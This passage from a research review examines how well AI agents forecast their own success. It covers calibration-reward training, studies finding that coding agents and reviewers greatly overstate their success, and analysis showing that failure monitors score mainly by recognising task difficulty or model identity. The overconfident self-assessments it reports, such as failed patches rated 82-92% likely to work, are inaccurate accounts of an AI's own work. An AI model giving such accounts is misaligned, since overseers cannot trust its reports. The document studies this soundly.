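| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the model does best by claiming to be certain.

Rewarding calibration alone creates another problem. A model with an honest forecast p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is zero when p is zero. It could therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and forecasting failure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds the two rewards together:

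reward = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. When q equals p, the answer's true chance of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating p as its confidence.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails here because its penalty has no limit. If it replaced the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right that forecast this honestly would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a forecast of zero, which earns 0.

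Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively). In a similar experiment on maths, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On six other sets of questions, the RLCR model trained on the multi-paragraph questions had a calibration error of 0.21, less than half that of the ordinarily trained model but still large.

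The AUROC on the paragraph questions also rose, from 0.50 to 0.69, while a linear probe on the ordinary model's last layer reached only 0.55. So training may do more than teach a model to report what a probe could already detect, although the last layer is often not the best place for a probe. With RLCR, however, the model states its confidence after writing its answer, so it does not forecast its success before attempting the task.

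### Training an agent on the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara applied the same idea to agents in October 2026. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld, and WebShop. At each step, it chose an action and then wrote a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Training scored every one of these numbers against the final outcome:

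r = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the confidence as a fraction, and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the agent stated 80% at some step, that step earned 0.96 if the attempt succeeded and 0.36 if it failed.

In the online version, the agent learned from its own live attempts. It tried each task six times, and training reinforced each step according to

(Y − average Y) + (r − average r)

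with both averages taken over the six attempts. If two of the six succeeded, a successful attempt got 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 from the first bracket. The second bracket favoured steps with better forecasts than the others. The full reward also included small terms for writing the number in the right format and for keeping the numbers spread out.

The offline version used recorded attempts by the untrained agent, one per game. The model learned to give better confidence estimates for these recordings, but its actions did not affect what happened next.

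| Environment | Before training | After offline training | Step depth and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The first two columns are AUROCs for the stated confidence, pooled over all steps. A high score may reflect little insight, even where the improvement looks large. In the last column, a predictor using only the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's latest output did better than the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Successful attempts end when the agent finishes the task, while failing ones tend to run longer, so a late step usually belongs to a failed attempt.

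Hathidara then removed the part of the confidence that depth and length could explain. After training, the remainder had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, up from 0.534, 0.479 and 0.509, so the agent had learned something beyond its position in the run. The WebShop figures are uncertain because that test had only about 20 successful steps.

The average entropy of the untrained model's output, a measure of uncertainty about each next token, contained useful information that the model's stated confidence did not. It gave AUROCs of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806. In ALFWorld, it outperformed even the trained model's stated confidence.

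The choice of scoring rule had little effect on how well the model's forecasts ranked its attempts. On WebShop, AUROC ranged from 0.820 to 0.882 across six calibration rewards, including absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. This is consistent with the theory, because proper rules are meant to reward truthful probabilities and AUROC measures only their order.

### What the live agent learned

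Hathidara trained the online agent in ALFWorld with four versions of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still succeeded in about 20% of its attempts.

Much of that fall came from the agent learning to give lower probabilities. Failed attempts last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to that 5%. After training, its Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. Always stating the average success rate would have scored in the same range, so over all steps the agent's probabilities were hardly more useful than that constant.

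The early steps are better evidence because the number of steps taken barely helps predict success there. For the first three steps, training raised the AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, while training that rewarded only the format of the confidence number gave 0.708. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

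The number the agent writes at the first step is the closest to a pre-execution forecast, because the agent has picked its first action but has not seen the result. In a test of 64 tasks without random sampling, the untrained agent wrote exactly 50% every time. Training raised the AUROC at this step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. A small model can therefore learn to give a somewhat informative forecast before it has any feedback.

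The trained agent mainly learned to recognise tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task, training had not clearly improved the agent's ability to tell them apart. Training did improve how the agent ranked tasks, but partly by letting it rank them well sooner, since the untrained agent could already do so after a few steps. If the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks in which its early confidence was highest, its success rate would have been about 36% before training and no higher afterwards.

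In TextWorld, the trained agent got better at distinguishing attempts at the same task during the first few steps. But it also wrote its confidence in the correct format more often, and a control experiment could not show which change was responsible. In live WebShop tests, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded, too few to draw a conclusion.

These models are far weaker than the agents now used for long tasks. The largest one in Hathidara's experiments had 14 billion parameters, and its AUROC rose only from 0.697 to 0.729, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Stronger models may have better information about their own limits, as the larger models of Kadavath and colleagues did. But they also reason for longer before they act, and longer reasoning made GPT-OSS's success harder to read from the model in advance.

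## The case against trusting agents' own forecasts: measured overconfidence

Most people who use an agent can't read its activations or retrain it, but they can ask it how likely it is to succeed. When researchers have asked, the agents' estimates have usually been far too high, and often only slightly better than random guessing at predicting which tasks would fail.

### Quick forecasts on short tasks

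Barkan and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test on 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and gave a percentage chance of solving it in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The instructions warned that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", but did not mention overconfidence.

The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success.

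More capable models were not generally better forecasters. Neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with general capability among the GPT and Llama models. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too, though from a low level. Most Claude models were still worse at ranking tasks than several of the GPT and Llama models.

Barkan and colleagues switched off these models' silent reasoning and told them to reply with only a number. A current agent asked about a real job would normally reason before answering, and might also look at the code. The results might therefore understate how well an agent can forecast when it has time to consider the task.

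### Forecasts after every step

Barkan and colleagues' other test on coding tasks allowed reasoning. It used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are too long for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls on each task. It estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task, and that some tasks might be impossible for it.

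Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. All ten were overconfident. The four that reasoned (o1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) were expected to forecast better than the others, but they did no better and sometimes worse. So the lack of reasoning in the BigCodeBench test probably does not explain the overconfidence there.

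Working on the task did not reliably improve the forecasts either. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off ranked tasks significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. At first this helped them rank solved tasks above failed ones, but by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start. Several ranked tasks much better again when asked to reflect on their submitted work.

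A steady rise in the average forecast is itself a sign of error. Suppose an agent will solve 60 of 100 tasks and correctly starts with an average forecast of 60%. As it learns more, its forecasts should rise on some tasks and fall on others, but the average should stay at 60%, because the agent will still solve 60 tasks. In symbols, for any stage of the work,

average of P(success | information so far) = P(success)

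If the average rises from 60% to 80%, the forecasts must be miscalibrated at the start, at the end or at both.

### Before, during and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on harder tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. For each model, a separate forecasting agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several stages.

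Before the attempt, the forecaster could read only the issue and the repository. During the attempt, it saw the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In another version of the review, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average forecast at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
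|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Before attempting the tasks, Gemini forecast an average 99% chance of success, but it solved 22% of them. Its Brier score was 0.77, almost the same as the 0.78 it would have got by forecasting certain success every time. GPT and Claude scored 0.33 and 0.34, also worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always forecasting 50%.

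The forecasts erred mostly toward overconfidence. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for solved tasks were below 30%.

Asking a second model would not have helped much. Before the attempts, all three models gave success estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

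The next table shows the AUROCs of the same forecasts.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After 25% of steps | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| After 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After 75% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For all three models, forecasts made before any work began ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patches did. This is surprising because the reviewer could see the patch.

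The difference could easily be due to chance. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. Even if the timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier forecast one time in eight. The results give reason to doubt that a finished patch makes forecasting much easier, but they don't show that early forecasts are better.

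With only 100 tasks, the intervals are also too wide to show that the pre-execution forecasts ranked tasks better than guessing. Barkan and colleagues used over ten times as many BigCodeBench tasks, so their finding that most models beat chance is more secure.

### Plausible patches and unhelpful doubt

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the reviewer, who sees reasonable-looking code and pays less attention to how the task could go wrong. On the qutebrowser dark-mode task, the first forecast was held to 45% by doubt about the Chromium setting. The reviewer of the failed patch gave 82%, noting that the patch added the new option and that the logic seemed sound.

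*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same overconfidence with three ways of asking for a forecast and offers a similar explanation, that an agent tends to justify an action it has committed to. Both explanations may account for overconfidence in reviews, but neither explains why forecasts are too high before the agent has a patch or an action to defend.

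Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence in reviews. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT's reviewer gave GPT's patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%. But Gemini's reviewer also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for Gemini's.

Confidence usually fell during the runs, dropping on 71% of the tasks for GPT and 97% for Claude. Claude's average forecast fell to 17%, below its actual success rate, but the reviewer of the finished patches then gave an average estimate of 61%.

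This doubt barely helped distinguish successful runs from failed ones. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the runs.

The Sonnet models in the other study became more confident as they worked, while Opus 4.5 became less confident. One possible reason is that the researchers asked differently. Barkan and colleagues had the agent judge its own run, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the record to a separate agent and told it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the question.

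### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

Telling reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. On one task, a patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results on the OpenLibrary website. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working because it added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The bug-finding reviewer read further into the code, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed.

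The instruction does not always work this well. In the authentication-service example, the ordinary reviewer gave the failed patch 92% and the bug-finding reviewer still gave it 85%.

A lower average forecast can come from better judgement or from general pessimism. To tell these apart, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far forecasts fell for passing and failing patches.

| Model | Average fall for passing patches | Average fall for failing patches |
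|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The instruction lowered all of GPT's forecasts by about the same amount, so it corrected part of the bias but didn't help identify bad patches. It seems to have lowered Gemini's and Claude's forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

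The bug-finding review took almost twice as many steps as an ordinary review and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. Kaddour and colleagues tested it only on finished patches. Asking an agent, before it starts, to list ways it might fail could have a similar effect, but the agent would have no code to inspect, so the exercise might just lower every forecast.

### Newer models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three more recent models to forecast their success on command-line tasks. The models were GLM-5.2, one of the strongest with openly available weights, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model saw only the task description and gave five estimates, which the researchers averaged. They compared this average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts at each task, a much more precise measure than a single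 attempt.

| Benchmark | Model | Average forecast | Success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

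The strongest model was the least overconfident, largely because it solved more tasks. On TBLite, the three models' average forecasts differed by only nine percentage points, while their success rates differed by 31. A model that always forecast 80% would become less overconfident as its abilities improved, without getting better at predicting its own limits. The trend among Claude models on BigCodeBench could have the same cause, although the GPT and Llama models did not show it.

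On one Terminal-Bench task, which involved logging in over a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. But on another task, Qwen forecast 18% and solved it once in 32 attempts, while GLM forecast 96% and solved it 29 times. So Qwen, the smaller model, sometimes forecast a low chance of success on a task it rarely solved.

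Overconfidence can be much larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then worked on them for almost three weeks with web access, calculation software and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or had faulty statements.

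The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87 long-open problems. It solved nine, each with a computer-checked proof or counterexample.

| Forecast | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The higher forecasts were still useful for choosing problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is probably greater because some of the solved problems were closely related.

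The model often gave a high forecast when it had found a promising method that did not lead to a complete proof. For the problem with the 90% forecast, it reduced the question to a set of inequalities but could not prove them. A plausible patch has a similar effect on a reviewer, but here the model had only a plausible plan.

The model chose the problems itself, which probably exaggerates its overconfidence. Even if its errors were random, a list restricted to forecasts of at least 50% would contain more forecasts that were too high than too low. Selection would not affect a calibrated forecaster, because 60% of the tasks it gave 60% would succeed whichever tasks it left out. So the forecasts on this list were miscalibrated, but the gap of 51 points may not apply to problems that someone else chose.

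At least one recent model seems to have the opposite bias, underestimating its own scores. *AgentTime* (2026) tested how well models could estimate their scores after finishing tasks from ProgramBench, a programming benchmark that gives partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, often guessing about 80% regardless of the result. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than ten points. For example, it estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

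Opus 5 may not be more modest in general. Two models recognised that their work on PHP's source code had gone badly, but both guessed about 70% when their true scores were 7% and 14.5%. A model whose guesses stay mostly between 70% and 90% will overrate poor work and underrate excellent work. The researchers also asked Opus 5 to estimate its score in a separate message after the work, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave their estimates in the same turn as the work. This could explain some of the change.

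These are judgements of finished work, so they don't show whether Opus 5 would underestimate its chances beforehand. The overconfidence section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report published with the model, doesn't show this either. It tests whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command that could change a system. Opus 5 got an almost perfect score, but a model can be careful with commands and still misjudge its chances on a long task. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

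### Correcting the forecasts

Someone with records of an agent's past forecasts and results can correct a consistent bias without changing the agent. Platt scaling does this with two fitted numbers, a and b:

log-odds of corrected forecast = a × (log-odds of stated forecast) + b

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The number b moves all the forecasts up or down, and the number a spreads them out or pulls them together.

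In the simplest case, a is 1 and the correction divides every forecast's odds by the same amount. Before its attempts, GPT-5.2-Codex forecast a 70% chance of success on average, and it succeeded 35% of the time. Dividing the odds by 4.3 turns a 70% forecast into 35%, 90% into about 68%, and 50% into about 19%.

Overconfidence alone is therefore a weak argument against using agents' forecasts. An agent that has never seen results from a benchmark has little way of knowing how hard the tasks are or how strict the tests are, but the person using it can often supply the success rate. Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling improved the calibration of GPT's patch reviews more than instructing the model to look for bugs did, at no extra cost per patch.

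The calibration error of 0.01 they report after scaling is probably too low to expect on new tasks. With 100 tasks and a 35% success rate, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would typically differ from the observed success rate by about four percentage points by chance. The much smaller error suggests that they fitted the curve to the same patches they used to test it.

A correction also can't add information that the forecasts lack. GPT's AUROC of 0.62 before its attempts is quite low. If its forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, perfect recalibration would move the forecasts for about two-thirds of the tasks to between 26% and 45%. The Brier score would be about 0.22, barely better than the 0.23 from giving every task the average success rate of 35%. Gemini's forecasts were nearly all close to 100%, so they would offer even less variation to use.

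A model whose stated forecasts barely separate its successes from its failures may still have information that would, since probes can find signs of success or failure that a model does not express. Gemini, for example, may just have had a tendency not to state probabilities below 99%. Recalibrating the stated numbers can't recover this information. Recovering it would require a different question, a probe or further training.

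The correction must also fit the current model. A rule that subtracted 20 points, based on the results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, would lower Opus 5's estimate from 86% to 66% on the run that scored 99.5%.

Another option is to show the model its record of successes and failures and let it correct itself. This worked only partly in Barkan and colleagues' experiment with work contracts, where every model's average forecast stayed above 50% after the model had failed about half of the tasks it had accepted.

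### Compared with people

People are often overconfident too, so a fair test of agents would compare them with human forecasters. Cash and co-authors (2025), whose work Barkan and colleagues summarise, asked people and language models to predict their performance on trivia and on questions about hand-drawn pictures. The models' forecasts were usually about as accurate as people's, or more so. The models' ability to rank questions was similar to what Barkan and colleagues found on coding tasks.

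Chenjun Xu and co-authors found that the difficulty of multiple-choice questions affected models' calibration less than it affected people's. Both studies also found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

The typical person may be too low a standard. Barkan and colleagues note that most people are poorly calibrated but a small fraction are quite well calibrated. Someone deciding whether to delegate a repair could ask an experienced engineer who knows the codebase and who might forecast much better than an average person answering trivia.

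The studies of coding agents do not include such a comparison, because having people both forecast and attempt hundreds of long repairs would be expensive. The evidence therefore gives reason to distrust agents' stated probabilities, but it does not show that a person would have predicted the same agent's failures any better.

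## How much of the outcome is settled by the task and how much by the run

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Before either run starts, nothing distinguishes them, so a forecast made then has to give both the same chance of success. An agent might say 60% when first asked and 70% when asked again, but the difference contains no information about a run that has not begun. The accuracy of these forecasts is therefore limited by how much of the outcome depends on the task rather than the run.

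### The limit set by luck

Even a forecaster who states an agent's true success rate p on a task can expect a Brier score no better than p(1 − p). This limit is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9 or 0.1.

Real benchmarks contain both tasks that an agent could either solve or fail and tasks where its result is nearly certain. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 53% of the tasks at least once but only 16% every time, so its results on the other 37% would be mixed. With a stronger model, Devstral-2, results would be mixed on 27% of the tasks.

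Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from how a model picks its next token. Tiny differences in hardware arithmetic can still change a token. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different approaches.

Newer models also succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Among four models in one setting, Opus had mixed results on the fewest tasks, 11, compared with 19 each for Gemini and Grok.

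### The task's share of the variation

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard formula to separate differences between tasks from luck. If m is an agent's average success rate over all the tasks, then

m(1 − m) = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)

The left side is the Brier score of a forecaster who states m for every task. The last term is the score of a forecaster who knows each task's success rate. Knowledge of the tasks could therefore lower the Brier score by at most the variance between tasks.

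Dividing that variance by the total variance gives the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting alongside accuracy. It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on a given task, and 0 if its success rate is the same on every task.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) describes a toy world in which an agent succeeds 90% of the time on the easy half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the total variance in outcomes is 0.25. Each task's success rate is 0.4 above or below that average, so the variance between tasks is 0.4², or 0.16. The task therefore accounts for 64% of the total variance, and luck accounts for the other 36%.

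Shi and Assunção analysed public records of real agents running on two older Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model had attempted 522 software issues at least four times. Differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs for 42%. Another 4.6% came from one model doing better on particular issues than the two models' general strengths would predict.

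Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found more consistent results in 147,002 coding runs by four agents, with an intraclass correlation between 0.71 and 0.82 for each agent. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Luck accounted for 34% of the variation.

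| Source | Agents and tasks | Share settled by the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search, hardest GAIA questions | 30% |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-5 with web search, same questions | 63% |
| Shi and Assunção | Two Llama models, software issues | 58% |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | One small agent, coding tasks | 66% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Four agents, software issues | 71–82% |

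GAIA is a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. The 58% for the Llama models adds the 4.6% for the match to the 53% for the issue, because a forecaster who knows which agent will run can use both. The 53% covers only the difficulty the two models shared, so it isn't comparable with figures for a single agent.

The remaining differences partly reflect the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on every task in a benchmark, so the task explains none of the variance in outcomes. If the designer adds an equal number of impossible tasks, the task's share of the variance rises to a third, although the agent is no more consistent on the original ones. Broken tests that reject every solution have the same effect. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns of a similar error when comparing agent configurations, where pooling scores from several tasks makes differences between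 the tasks look like differences between the configurations.

How much of the outcome is settled by the task also depends on the agent. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly, and most of the variation in its results was luck. GPT-5 answered 44% correctly and was much more consistent about which questions it got right. There were only 26 questions at this level, so both estimates are rough.

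Much of a task's difficulty carries over from one scaffold to another. Srinivasan and colleagues compared Qwen3.5's results in two scaffolds on the same 7,102 tasks. The model solved 47% of them in one scaffold and 33% in the other, but its success rates on individual tasks had a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two scaffolds. The true agreement is probably higher, because these two sets of records contain only about two runs per task on average. Lee and colleagues found much closer agreement between scaffolds when they averaged over many agents.

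### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Researchers usually test a predictor of agent failure by collecting runs of many tasks and computing a single AUROC. This pooled AUROC compares every successful run with every failed run, even if they come from different tasks. Within-task AUROC compares successes and failures only when the same agent produced both on the same task.

In the toy world, suppose the forecaster knows only whether a task is easy or hard, and forecasts 90% or 10% accordingly. Nine-tenths of the successes come from easy tasks and nine-tenths of the failures come from hard ones, so a random pair of runs is one of four kinds:

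| Successful run | Failed run | Share of pairs | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81% | The success |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9% | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9% | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1% | The failure |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90. The within-task AUROC is 0.50, because every run of a task has the same forecast.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a real example with the same numbers. An agent attempted two issues from the Django web framework ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-task AUROC of 0.50.

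On a full benchmark, pairs from the same task hardly affect the pooled figure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split it into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of success-failure pairs in which both runs come from the same task and agent. If the data include several agents, the second part also covers pairs from different agents. In one set of 5,000 runs, ten for each of 500 tasks, w was 0.00068. Even if a monitor ranked each task's runs perfectly, these same-task pairs would add only about 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC.

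A forecaster can score highly without looking at the run it is forecasting. A "difficulty oracle", which predicts each run's outcome from the same agent's other attempts at the same task, had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on 80,036 runs by agents built on three Llama models. Its within-task AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level. Published monitors that read the agent's work often have reported pooled AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, so those scores alone are not evidence that a monitor has learned anything about how a run is going.

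### What early monitors detect

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained monitors on the first few turns of each run, using features such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions. The table shows the results for the Llama agents.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

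For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.66. Someone who saw only the pooled figures would think both monitors worked moderately well.

They also rebuilt Automata, a monitor that summarises a run as a sequence of activities. Its published test included a checkpoint a quarter of the way through each run, which can't be located until the run's final length is known. When they used a fixed number of turns instead, the AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.57. After the first turn, the within-task AUROC was only 0.507. Kaddour and colleagues also placed their mid-run checkpoints at fractions of the full run, so their forecasters could have picked up similar information about the final length from the length of the record.

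Probes of a model's activations did no better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the recorded runs of Silva and colleagues to train probes that predicted the final outcome after one to ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna, where 0.5 is chance. There were enough Laguna data to make a true value above about 0.55 unlikely, but not enough to rule out a weaker signal.

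The activations contained detailed information about the run's length and the repository the agent was working in. A probe could use either to separate tasks that usually succeed from tasks that usually fail. This may also explain some of the high AUROCs in *Doomed from the Start*, where probes predicted failure after a single round of a text-based game. This possibility does not overturn Silva and colleagues' finding that probes can detect whether an agent's current code is correct, because that is a different prediction.

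Training an agent to forecast its own outcome has not clearly solved the problem either, since Hathidara's trained agent was no better at telling apart attempts at the same household task.

### A second look at EarlyEval

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to make benchmark tests cheaper. It stops an agent's run once it can confidently predict the outcome, and records that prediction as the result. The monitor learns from other agents' runs on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut 26% of the agents' steps and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of the runs it stopped. The agents' measured success rates changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

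Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues retested EarlyEval's features on Qwen3-Coder's runs on tasks that were not in the training data. Before the agent acted, the pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72, while the within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500. After one step, the within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. Even at the end of the run, it was below 0.58, compared with a pooled AUROC of up to 0.77.

EarlyEval can still be useful for its original purpose, which is to estimate how many tasks an agent would solve. That estimate can reasonably rely on the fact that almost every agent fails certain tasks. The original test made this easier because the monitor had data from other agents' attempts at the same tasks. The retest matters for someone who wants to stop a run because it is going badly. They need information about how the run is going, and EarlyEval seems to have very little of it.

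### Recognising the model instead of the run

When the data includes runs from several models, a monitor can also score well by identifying which model produced each run. Shi and Assunção tested this on public runs in which seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, each attempted every SWE-bench Verified task once. Their monitors received the agent's work but not the task description or the model's identity.

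After 20 steps, the monitors had pooled AUROCs of about 0.62 or 0.63. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the task reached 0.92.

They then compared runs of the same task by different models. Predicting success only from which model had produced each run gave an AUROC of 0.72, while the monitors scored about 0.60. The monitors scored 0.68 or 0.69 when the generally stronger model had succeeded and the weaker one had failed, but only 0.42, worse than guessing, when the results were reversed. The monitors had apparently learned to recognise the models and to expect failure from the weaker ones.

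Adding a monitor's score to task difficulty and model identity as predictors of the outcome made no meaningful difference in any of 18 configurations. But most of these monitors relied on word frequencies, so a more capable monitor might detect something they missed.

### Harder to predict as models improve

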